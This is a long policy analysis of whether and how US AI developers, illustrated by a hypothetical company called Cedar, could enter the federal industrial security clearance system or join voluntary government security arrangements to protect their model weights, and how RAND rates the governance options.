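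Even with a willing sponsor, a company must need access to classified information as part of "a legitimate U.S. Government or foreign government requirement". Cedar doesn't meet this condition, because it needs better security rather than classified information. Alder has a clearance and could sponsor Cedar as a subcontractor, but only for work in which Cedar's staff had to see classified information. The two companies could not avoid this by forming a joint venture. Under the manual's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a joint venture must have a classified contract or a sponsor of its own.

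The need can come from outside the US government, for example from a secret project for the British government, but the sponsor would still have to be a US agency or a cleared company.

Cedar would also have to be organized and located in the United States, have a record of obeying the law, and have senior managers who could obtain clearances. It would be ineligible if a federal agency had excluded the company or those managers from government contracts. This rule might block a developer that had fallen out with the government, though it is unclear whether a supply chain designation like Anthropic's would count as an exclusion.

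The rule has practical advantages for the government, which pays to investigate the people it clears under the NISP. DCSA has only one field employee for every 38 facilities, and open enrollment could overload it with companies that have no classified information to protect. The manual also forbids companies from using a clearance in advertising, except to recruit for jobs that require one. Even if Cedar found a sponsor, it therefore could not promote its chatbot as the product of a government-cleared company.

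### How long a clearance takes

After a sponsor makes its request, DCSA examines how the company is organized, has its senior managers and security officers investigated, and reviews its foreign ties. DCSA can grant an interim clearance while the investigations continue, entirely at its own discretion.

Foreign investment can slow this process considerably. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), which the Defense Department funded, found that reviewing foreign ties and agreeing on safeguards commonly takes 40 weeks or more. Final approval of the agreements and their supporting policies can take years. Several leading AI developers have raised money from Gulf sovereign wealth funds, so they could expect close attention at this stage. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months.

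Some of the delay occurs before DCSA receives an application. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, heard that agencies are often unwilling to sponsor companies or do not understand how. Agencies also rarely supply a DD Form 254 while companies are still competing for a contract. Companies described a "checklist mentality", confusing terminology and a lot of manual work once an application reaches DCSA. The online system can lock a company out while DCSA processes a change in its circumstances, which delays other updates.

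These complaints come from industry, and officials might reply that incomplete applications cause many of the delays. MITRE counts 6,734 companies in its sample, but it heard directly from only 105 organizations. The other 6,629 were clients or members of the service providers and industry groups that took part. Only five of the 105 were nontraditional defense contractors, the category that most resembles an AI start-up. The study is therefore better evidence of which problems occur than of how often they affect a company like Cedar.

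### No clearance for a rainy day

A company has no right to keep its clearance in reserve for future work. Under ISOO's directive, DCSA terminates a clearance when the company no longer needs classified information. But under the manual, DCSA "may" terminate it after consulting the agencies concerned, so a company between projects might keep its clearance for a while.

MITRE proposed relaxing this requirement. It recommended that the Defense Department set the eligibility periods for both companies and individuals at five years, which would create a larger pool of companies ready for classified work. It would also replace the term "facility clearance" with separate terms for eligibility and access. That distinction could benefit a commercial technology company if the government could find the company eligible before a project arose and grant access later.

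The study's main recommendations would keep sponsorship but make it faster. They include issuing more DD Form 254s by the time an agency invites bids, and using software to check applications and track their progress. MITRE blamed the way officials applied law and basic policy, which it concluded were rarely the problem themselves.

ISOO has been working on a wider reform. At the March 2026 advisory committee meeting, ISOO's director described plans to present consolidated recommendations for changing NISP policy, according to the National Archives transcript. In mid-July, the manual still barred companies from applying for their own clearances, and neither ISOO nor the defense department appears to have proposed removing that ban since.

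### Clearance before a contract

A bidder can obtain a clearance before it wins a contract. An agency may sponsor a company at any stage, including the bidding, where the company needs classified information to take part. DCSA can process clearances for the employees who will prepare the bid at the same time as the company's. The agency can award the contract before DCSA finishes, as long as the company doesn't start the classified work until then.

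Suppose the Army wants an AI system to plan repairs and includes a Secret list of equipment failures in its request for bids. The Army sponsors Cedar, which receives a clearance, reads the list and submits an offer. Cedar has duties under the NISP as soon as it receives the clearance. If the Army chooses Birch instead and Cedar has no other need for classified information, DCSA terminates Cedar's clearance.

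If DCSA is too slow for Cedar to compete, the Army can ask DCSA to continue and qualify Cedar for future classified work with any agency. The Army cannot ask for this if Cedar caused the delay by failing to cooperate. This is the closest the rules come to a general-purpose clearance, but it still begins with a real competition and ends if no classified work follows.

An agency can also ask for a limited clearance, which covers only that agency's classified information and a single, narrowly defined project. The agency must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk. A limited clearance might suit a developer with a small, temporary role, but the developer would still have to meet the normal eligibility requirements.

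In principle, an official worried about Cedar's security could invite it to compete for classified work mainly to get its managers vetted, though that would be an odd use of the process. The agency would need a genuine project, Cedar would have to want it, and the vetting might not include the engineers who can copy the weights. Agencies seldom issue a DD Form 254 during a competition, so probably few companies enter the program this way, even when the need is real.

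### The review of unreleased models

An AI company could need access to classified information because the government is reviewing its models, even if the government buys nothing from it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs officials to develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

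Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, and can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Officials are supposed to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Suppose the NSA finds, through a classified test, that Cedar's new model can break into a control system used by power stations. To explain the result fully, the agency would need to show Cedar's engineers classified information. The NSA is part of the defense department and could sponsor Cedar for that purpose. It could reasonably argue that it needs Cedar to understand the problem so the company can fix it.

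It would usually be easier to give Cedar an unclassified summary, or to tell it only that the model had crossed the threshold. A review lasts no more than 30 days, and Cedar's clearance could easily take ten times as long. A standing arrangement to test every new Cedar model would therefore be a more plausible reason for sponsorship than a single review.

The order does not provide for clearing developers or set a standard for how they guard their weights. Its requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the government's access, so they protect Cedar's model from leaks or misuse by officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract attackers. It also predicts that participants will face more probing questions about their models'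 design, training data and safety tests.

The same order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators would help find and repair software flaws. The clearinghouse is also unlikely to require many new clearances, because the repairs have to reach thousands of companies that have none.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House finished the review framework in August without disclosing how officials would measure models or when companies would start taking part (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It could contain terms on clearances that the order does not.

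According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, and the framework reportedly excludes open models. Five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would identify risky models and whether developers could appeal. The NSA has a key role in the reviews, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

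The NSA may already be doing more than the order describes. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, officials must be telling developers some of what they have found, and some of that could be classified. But Anthropic has had a facility clearance, and OpenAI probably has one, so the NSA could discuss classified findings with their cleared staff without sponsoring either company again.

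### Testing agreements

The Commerce Department has tested AI models under voluntary agreements for longer. Its testing center signed the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 the center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

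By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies can join the tests.

The May agreements "support testing in classified environments", but this testing need not bring a company into the NISP. Officials can install Cedar's model on a classified network, ask it secret questions and keep the answers there. Cedar would not need a clearance for this, just as it would not need one if a cleared cloud company ran the model for the government.

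Officials can also rewrite their advice so that uncleared people can use it. In 2025 Anthropic described how the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had helped it detect dangerous nuclear questions. The agency prepared a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, and not everyone who worked on the filter had to see the secrets behind the list.

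Neither the NIST announcement nor the June order mentions sponsoring developers, and no agency has publicly said that it sponsored one for testing. Anthropic has had both a testing agreement and a facility clearance, but its work for defense and intelligence agencies is a more likely reason for the clearance. Most of the other companies with testing agreements also supply AI for classified networks, so their clearances would not show that an agency had sponsored them for testing. A clearance for a developer like Cedar, with a powerful model and no other government business, would be better evidence.

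The center might struggle to manage many such cases. It has a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent published evaluations, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Such a promise gives companies no reason to see classified information, and the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

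If the NSA or the Commerce Department did sponsor Cedar, Cedar would take on the usual duties, but only for as long as it needed the secret test results. As with Alder's maintenance records, Cedar would have to protect the results but not its commercial weights.

### The critical infrastructure route

President Obama added another way into the NISP in February 2015. His Executive Order 13691 encouraged companies to share information about cyber threats with each other and the government. It also amended the order that created the NISP so that the Department of Homeland Security could share classified information with companies that were not ordinary contractors.

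Two of the amendments matter most. Section 201(d) in the National Archives text requires the operating manual to provide for sharing classified information through a "designated critical infrastructure program" with people and organizations that the secretary of homeland security chooses. Section 202(d) lets the secretary decide who is eligible for that information, including "parties to agreements with such program". The secretary can also inspect participants or arrange for the defense secretary or the CIA director to do so.

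The phrase about parties to agreements allows the program to include a company that sells nothing to the government and receives no grant or license from it. Obama's order designated a Homeland Security cyber center, now part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as a critical infrastructure protection program. The center could sign voluntary agreements with groups that companies form to share threat information. Companies can organize these groups around any shared interest, so AI developers could create one without belonging to an official critical infrastructure sector. However, the group would be the party to the agreement, so it might be unclear whether the program includes its individual members.

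ISOO's directive calls the resulting arrangement the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program. It is open only to companies that do not need to store classified information, have no other agreement requiring access to it, and do not already have a clearance. Those conditions exclude Alder but fit Cedar very well.

Homeland Security can even sponsor a company under foreign control if the department proposes safeguards to the other agencies that run the NISP. The department must be able to release the information to the foreign country involved, and none of it can be nuclear information covered by the Atomic Energy Act. The arrangement cannot interfere with the company's duties under other federal rules, such as those on arms exports. If another agency objects to the safeguards, the secretary can take the dispute to the president's national security adviser.

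For Cedar, this would mean signing an information-sharing agreement with Homeland Security and sending a few cleared employees to read threat reports at a government site. This would bring Cedar into the NISP without a classified contract, but it would do little to protect Cedar's weights. Homeland Security's right to inspect would depend on the agreement, because section 203(f) of the order still applies, and there would be little to inspect at a company that could not keep classified material. The main benefit would be the warnings. If a report described how Chinese hackers were breaking into data centers, Cedar's security team could look for the same methods, though the cleared employees would be limited in what they could tell their colleagues.

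It is unclear whether Homeland Security has cleared any company under the 2015 amendments. The directive and the manual both contain rules for the program, and the department must keep a record of participants' status, but it does not appear to publish a count. The department gave no presentation at the March 2026 advisory committee meeting, but that is weak evidence of inactivity, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has licensees in the NISP, did not present either.

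### Clearing a person instead of a company

Homeland Security also has an older program that clears individuals. In August 2010 Obama signed Executive Order 13549, which covers state, local and tribal officials and people in the private sector who help protect critical infrastructure. A federal agency sponsors each person, normally for access no higher than Secret. The order also allows the secretary of homeland security to include other people who need a clearance but cannot get one through the NISP. The NISP order expressly preserves the secretary's authority over this program.

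Cedar's head of security might therefore obtain a Secret clearance and attend a classified briefing on attacks against AI companies. They would sign a nondisclosure agreement and face criminal penalties for leaking the information. Cedar would not sign DD Form 441, declare its investors or admit DCSA's inspectors. The security partnerships that Trump's June 5 memo offers to AI companies could use personal clearances in the same way.

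This is probably the easiest way to get secret warnings to a developer like Cedar. The drawback, for someone who wants the government to supervise AI security, is that only the employee takes on a duty of secrecy, and the company takes on no obligations. If Cedar wanted that employee to keep the reports at its offices, it would need a facility that met the NISP's standards.

### Would it help to call AI critical infrastructure?

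In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for its cybersecurity. There are now 16 such sectors, including energy, finance and communications. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the proposed sector would cover model weights and designs, data centers, specialized chips and the systems used to deliver AI services.

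In their proposal, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that many services now depend on a few models, so an attack on one could disrupt several industries. Maksimov favors CISA because it already manages eight sectors and coordinates cybersecurity across the government. Johnson also points to Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centers, which disrupted internet services.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects the government to treat the most advanced models as critical infrastructure eventually. He doubts this requires a new sector, because the existing information technology and telecommunications sectors might cover them. The space and cloud computing industries have also asked for their own sectors. Hayden also predicts a fight over which agency would lead, and the Commerce and Treasury departments already have prominent roles in AI security.

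His point about existing sectors only partly weakens the case for a new one. A separate sector could give AI developers a clear contact in government and their own place in emergency planning. Designation influences how agencies divide limited resources, and it can bring free help responding to attacks, security software, and threat intelligence suited to the industry. It would also make personal clearances for Cedar's security staff easier to justify under the 2010 order.

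Making AI a critical infrastructure sector might indirectly create one duty. A 2022 law requires certain companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, under rules that CISA writes. CISA could then cover AI developers in those rules, if it can't already cover them as information technology companies. Cedar would have to report only if the rules covered it.

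Even after designation, Cedar would need either a sponsor or an agreement with Homeland Security under the 2015 amendments to enter the NISP. Designation would not give Cedar a facility clearance or make its weights classified. It also would not allow DCSA to inspect Cedar's servers, vet its engineers or limit its foreign investors. Hotels and shopping malls are part of the commercial facilities sector, but that does not require them to follow the operating manual.

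Chemical plants show that the critical infrastructure label has little effect without a supporting law. Under a program that began in 2007, Homeland Security required high-risk plants to adopt security plans, check certain staff and visitors for terrorist ties, and admit inspectors. When Congress let the underlying law lapse in July 2023, CISA lost its power to enforce those duties, even though chemicals remained one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

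## What would voluntary participation accomplish?

Voluntary participation could give an AI developer useful warnings and an outside check on its security, but the developer could drop most of its promises once they became inconvenient. A developer that does no classified work could sign a government security agreement covering its model weights, join a government security partnership, or copy the operating manual's controls on its own. Only the security agreement would give officials a right to inspect, and no developer appears to have signed one.

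### A security agreement for model weights

Suppose Cedar wants to sign a DD Form 441 that covers its weights. DCSA would normally refuse because Cedar has no sponsor and needs no classified information, so assume the Defense Department makes an exception.

Signing the standard form would achieve very little, because Cedar has no classified information and no cleared staff. To achieve more, the two sides would have to rewrite the terms. The Department of Defense form allows "mutual agreements" that adapt the manual to a company's business, but that wording seems meant for adjusting procedures rather than changing what the manual protects, so a written amendment to the agreement itself would be safer.

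| Part of the agreement | Standard form | Rewritten to cover weights |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Almost nothing to protect | Cedar limits who can copy the weights, watches for theft and reports incidents |
| Classification guidance | Nothing to mark | Still nothing, because the weights remain unclassified |
| Staff clearances | No employee needs one | Still none; officials would need another legal basis for background investigations |
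| Subcontractors | No classified subcontracts | Cedar checks the security of any cloud company that hosts the weights |
| Government reviews | Little to inspect | Officials can inspect the servers and procedures that protect the weights |
| Leaving | 30 days' notice from either side | The same, unless the two sides change it |
| Costs | Cedar pays | Cedar pays |

DCSA's right of review would matter most, because it would let the agency check how Cedar guards its weights and report any deficiencies. Cedar would also have to tell the truth, since knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material to the agency's work is a crime. An executive who certified a self-inspection that never took place could be prosecuted, even though the government had paid Cedar nothing.

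Ignoring a bad report would have much milder consequences, because Cedar has no clearance or classified contract to lose. The government could sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to put a dollar value on its loss. Cedar might also argue that there was no contract, because a contract normally requires each side to give something. Most of the government's promises in the form concern classification and clearances, which are useless to Cedar. A promise of regular threat briefings would weaken that argument by giving Cedar something useful.

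Suppose DCSA's reviewers visit in March and find that 200 engineers can copy the weights, although only 20 need to. Cedar decides that cutting off the other 180 would delay its next model, and on April 1 it gives notice that it is leaving the agreement. The agreement ends on May 1, and all 200 engineers can still copy the weights.

A company with classified documents could not leave so easily, because the agreement binds it until it gives the documents up. The two sides could write a similar term for weights. But Cedar would not hand over its own model, so the term would bind it until it deleted the weights, and few companies would volunteer for that. The government can also leave on 30 days' notice, so an administration in an unrelated dispute with Cedar could end the reviews just as quickly.

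### Could DCSA do the checking?

DCSA would have trouble reviewing an AI lab well. It trains new industrial security representatives in the NISP's requirements and its own procedures, and that training would help little in judging who can copy files from a large training cluster. Its computer specialists would be better suited, but they already oversee thousands of classified systems.

GAO found that DCSA had more than 1,000 open security vulnerabilities on record in fiscal year 2025, meaning weaknesses that someone could exploit to reach classified information. It also found that DCSA had not developed the analytic tools that field staff need to spot the most important risks across a region. Overseeing an AI lab would be harder still, because DCSA has little experience recognizing attacks on model weights.

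In 2019, DCSA set up the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, which deals with cleared companies that keep no classified material on site. Cedar would closely resemble these companies. GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, about a quarter of that workforce. Participants in every group described the center as understaffed, limited in how much risk it reduced, and unpopular with industry, though their account of industry's views is secondhand. DCSA officials acknowledged that they had not comprehensively assessed the center, including what resources it needs.

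The Defense Department agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, and DCSA's spending on industrial security rose by more than half between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, partly to develop its new data system. A few AI labs would add little to DCSA's list of facilities, so DCSA could manage the extra visits. Finding reviewers who understand the labs' systems would probably be harder, since the labs compete for the same people.

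### Partnerships for "willing" companies

Section 4(c) of the June 2026 national security memo offers developers help without requiring a security agreement. The White House gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The NSA was to work through its AI Security Center. The partnerships may include:

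- threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses in an AI system
- help with vetting staff
- joint research on security problems that companies cannot solve alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centers
- technical support like that given to defense suppliers.

One aim is to stop malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The NISP's controls would do little to prevent this, because the rival can collect the answers through an ordinary customer account without access to the weights.

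For Cedar, the help with vetting might be the most valuable part. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that people using false identities had applied for jobs and would keep doing so, and that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they joined. A private background check can confirm a degree or a criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files for a link to a foreign spy service. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise lists classified intelligence and secure computing among the things only the federal government can provide. The government might still have to limit what it told Cedar about an applicant, to protect its sources and the applicant's privacy.

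The memo includes no specific requests in return. An agency could attach its own conditions, such as keeping its warnings confidential, but Cedar could decline them and go without the help. If a red team showed that an outsider could reach Cedar's weights, Cedar would still decide whether to fix the problem. Nobody would inspect the company afterwards unless it agreed. If it stopped participating, it would lose future warnings and support, but it would have to keep protecting any secrets it had learned.

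Cedar could not rely on the help either. The memo makes everything subject to available funds and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. If the NSA's experts were busy helping a larger lab, Cedar could only ask again.

### What officials have set up since

The deadline for the partnerships was October 3, 2026. Officials do not appear to have announced any partnerships under section 4(c) by early December. They may have formed some privately, as they often do with intelligence work. The NSA's dealings with the labs over cryptography stayed secret for months.

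The most visible new arrangement is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4. Its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted CISA's absence.

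Clayton is also one of the officials responsible for the section 4(c) partnerships, so the task force could end up organizing them. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. VandeHei also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the staff and skills to test the best models this way. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day clock and told labs to report incidents. That clock should run out around February 2027. The instruction to report came with a warning that failing to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but a task force cannot create a legal duty to report.

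### The defense department's earlier program

The defense department has more than a decade of experience with a similar partnership. Under 32 CFR Part 236, it has run a voluntary program since 2012 to share information about cyberattacks with its suppliers. A company signs a standard agreement, the department sends it warnings about hackers' methods, and the company reports what it sees on its own networks. It does not have to act on the warnings. Either side can leave at any time, without even the 30 days' notice that DD Form 441 requires. (A separate part of the regulation makes some incident reports mandatory for defense contractors, whether or not they join.)

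For most of the program's life, a company needed a facility clearance to take part. In 2024 the department opened it to contractors whose own systems handle certain sensitive but unclassified defense information. About 1,000 companies belonged at the time, and the change made roughly 80,000 eligible.

That figure isn't a fair measure of the wider program, because most of the 80,000 had only just become eligible. But thousands of cleared companies could have joined earlier, and most had not, even though the program was free, easy to leave and run by their biggest customer. Smaller suppliers may have lacked the staff to use technical warnings, which would be less of a problem for a leading AI lab.

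Birch could join if it received sensitive drawings for its spare-parts tool. Cedar still could not, because it has no defense contract, but Section 4(c) could give it the kind of support that defense suppliers get. In both cases the developer would learn more about its attackers without accepting a minimum security standard.

### Copying the manual without the government

The operating manual is public, so Cedar could immediately adopt most of its controls, from an insider threat program to annual self-inspections, and apply them directly to its model weights. Cedar could also apply them to every engineer who runs the training cluster, including those a facility clearance would not cover.

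Some labs already do part of this. According to Constantin, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and restricts parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic says it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks, and it has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for insider threats. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where its most advanced AI team works. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information after an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI.

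Cedar could not copy everything in the manual. It cannot order a federal background investigation, and it could not safely copy the manual's preference for US citizens, because federal law forbids most employers to favor citizens over green card holders or refugees when hiring. The law makes an exception where a regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A cleared company can use that exception for its classified jobs, but a company that follows the manual voluntarily probably cannot.

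Cedar would have no obligations under this arrangement unless it made a promise to someone. It would check its own compliance or pay an auditor to do so, and it could drop a control by changing its internal policy.

### Who can enforce a private promise?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made promises of this kind on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If a signatory broke the accord, the government would need some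 other law to punish it.

Consumer protection law is one possibility. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices. In 2020 it accused Zoom, the video call company, of exaggerating its encryption. In a settlement, Zoom agreed to a security program and outside assessments every two years, but it paid no fine to the agency. A company that breaks such a settlement can owe large penalties, so the FTC has much more power after a first offense. Cedar's subscribers probably care more about the privacy of their own conversations than about who can copy the model, so the FTC might find it hard to show that a false claim about weights had affected their decision to subscribe.

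Investors have a better reason to care, because a stolen model could wipe out much of a developer's value. Securities law forbids materially false statements to them, including in private share sales. The leading test of how this applies to security promises is the case that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought against SolarWinds in 2023, after Russian hackers compromised the company's software. The SEC sued partly over a website statement describing strong password and access controls. A federal judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim about that statement proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so the court never decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

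Cedar could reduce this risk by promising less. For example, it could say "We take security seriously," which is too vague to prove false, instead of "no more than 20 people can copy our weights." A lawyer worried about lawsuits would prefer the first sentence, but the second would be far more useful to anyone judging the company's security.

Listed companies must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the attorney general allows a delay for national security or public safety. Anthropic has been subject to this rule since it listed in November. The rule encourages companies to prevent thefts they would have to announce, but it doesn't set a security standard for doing so. It also depends on the company noticing the theft.

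Customers can make a company's promises binding by writing them into contracts. A bank that buys Cedar's service might require staff vetting, annual audits and notice of any breach, and could leave if Cedar failed to comply. Large customers have real influence, but they mainly want to protect their own data, and a thief could copy Cedar's weights without taking any of it. Cedar would then have broken its promise, but the bank would have little financial loss to claim in court. Cedar would have a stronger reason to protect the weights if the contract let the bank leave immediately after a theft.

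An outside audit can show whether Cedar does what it promised. Its value depends on what the auditor may examine and who reads the result. If Cedar left its training cluster out of the audit, it could get a clean report on its customer service systems while hundreds of people could still copy its weights. Companies usually show detailed security reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. An audit also creates evidence, because executives who ignored a written warning would find that hard to explain later to a regulator or a court.

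State law goes further by making some promises mandatory. California requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Each developer still writes its own framework, so a cautious developer may promise little that it could fail to do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of AI laws through June 2026, found that modest state bills reflecting industry practice had passed while the most demanding ones had failed. Voluntary promises can therefore become legal duties, but usually only after the leading companies have accepted them.

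### How RAND rates the options

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares four ways to improve security at AI developers. It draws on a study of seven security regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, as well as earlier research and interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

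| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | Low |
| Security authorization for developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

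Section 4(c) offers something close to self-regulation with government help, which includes sharing intelligence and giving developers access to the government's security testing and personnel vetting. Mitch and colleagues thought this could improve security in particular areas, but only at companies that chose to work with the government. They expected market pressure to produce uneven standards across the industry.

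These ratings are informed judgments rather than measurements. Nobody had tried the three formal systems on AI developers. The seven case studies were all of organized compliance regimes, so they provide better evidence about what makes a set of rules work than about how companies behave without one. The top rating for government standards assumes that Congress passes a strong law and that a capable agency enforces it. Gifts from Open Philanthropy and other donors supported the research, and RAND says the donors had no influence over the findings.

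The report's explanation of why security regimes succeed may be more useful than the ratings. It identifies four necessary elements: a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, compliance checks, and a way to enforce the rules. Cedar's adapted DD Form 441 would have requirements and checks, but DCSA would need new expertise and would have almost no way to enforce the requirements. A section 4(c) partnership would provide expert help but no clear requirements, compliance checks, or enforcement. Private adoption could have clear requirements and good audits, but enforcement would depend on whether Cedar had made a specific promise to customers or investors.

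Industry certification could come closer to a full regime. Under RAND's version, a company would volunteer to join but then accept binding standards, outside audits and public notice if it lost its certificate. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a strong example from the securities industry, can fine or expel brokers. But federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it, and the SEC supervises its work. An AI developer could leave an organization that had neither mandatory membership nor government supervision.

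### The case for voluntary terms

The biggest advantage of voluntary terms is how quickly they can begin, which RAND did not rate for any of the approaches. Officials can offer a developer a threat briefing as soon as they have something to share. A legal requirement can take years, which is too late if a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal a model now. Congress ordered a foreign ownership rule for unclassified defense contracts in 2019, and it is still not in force.

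Voluntary terms may also draw more cooperation. Companies tend to tell inspectors what the rules require, and their lawyers may discourage them from volunteering more. Aviation offers some support for this. Since the 1970s, American pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes to a system run by NASA, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. Officials learn about dangers that pilots might otherwise have hidden for fear of punishment. But the system works alongside mandatory safety rules, and pilots value the leniency because they could otherwise lose their licenses.

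The cryptography discoveries of 2026 are a more recent example, since the companies had no evident legal duty to report them. According to VandeHei, the NSA then issued its public warning sooner than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had expected, and all three welcomed its guidance. *Government-industry collaboration vital to managing AI risks, competition with nations* (Starks, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has argued for this kind of collaboration and warned against overregulation.

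Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well such cooperation works. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for AI after the administration decided not to publish its framework for reviewing models, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). An intelligence partnership needs some secrecy, but if the public cannot learn which companies take part or what they have agreed to do, it cannot tell when one stops cooperating.

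The record of earlier promises is not encouraging. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, which included protecting unreleased model weights. Eight more followed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In a 2025 paper, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed that they had kept such commitments. The average score for securing model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, so the scores show only that outsiders could not tell whether most of them had kept their commitments.

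The companies most likely to volunteer are those that already take theft seriously. A developer that neglects security to save money has the least reason to invite NSA testing, and its weights may be the easiest to steal. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered turning the September accord into binding regulation. A partnership that had already tested its methods at several labs would give the people drafting those rules better information about which controls protect weights and how much they cost.
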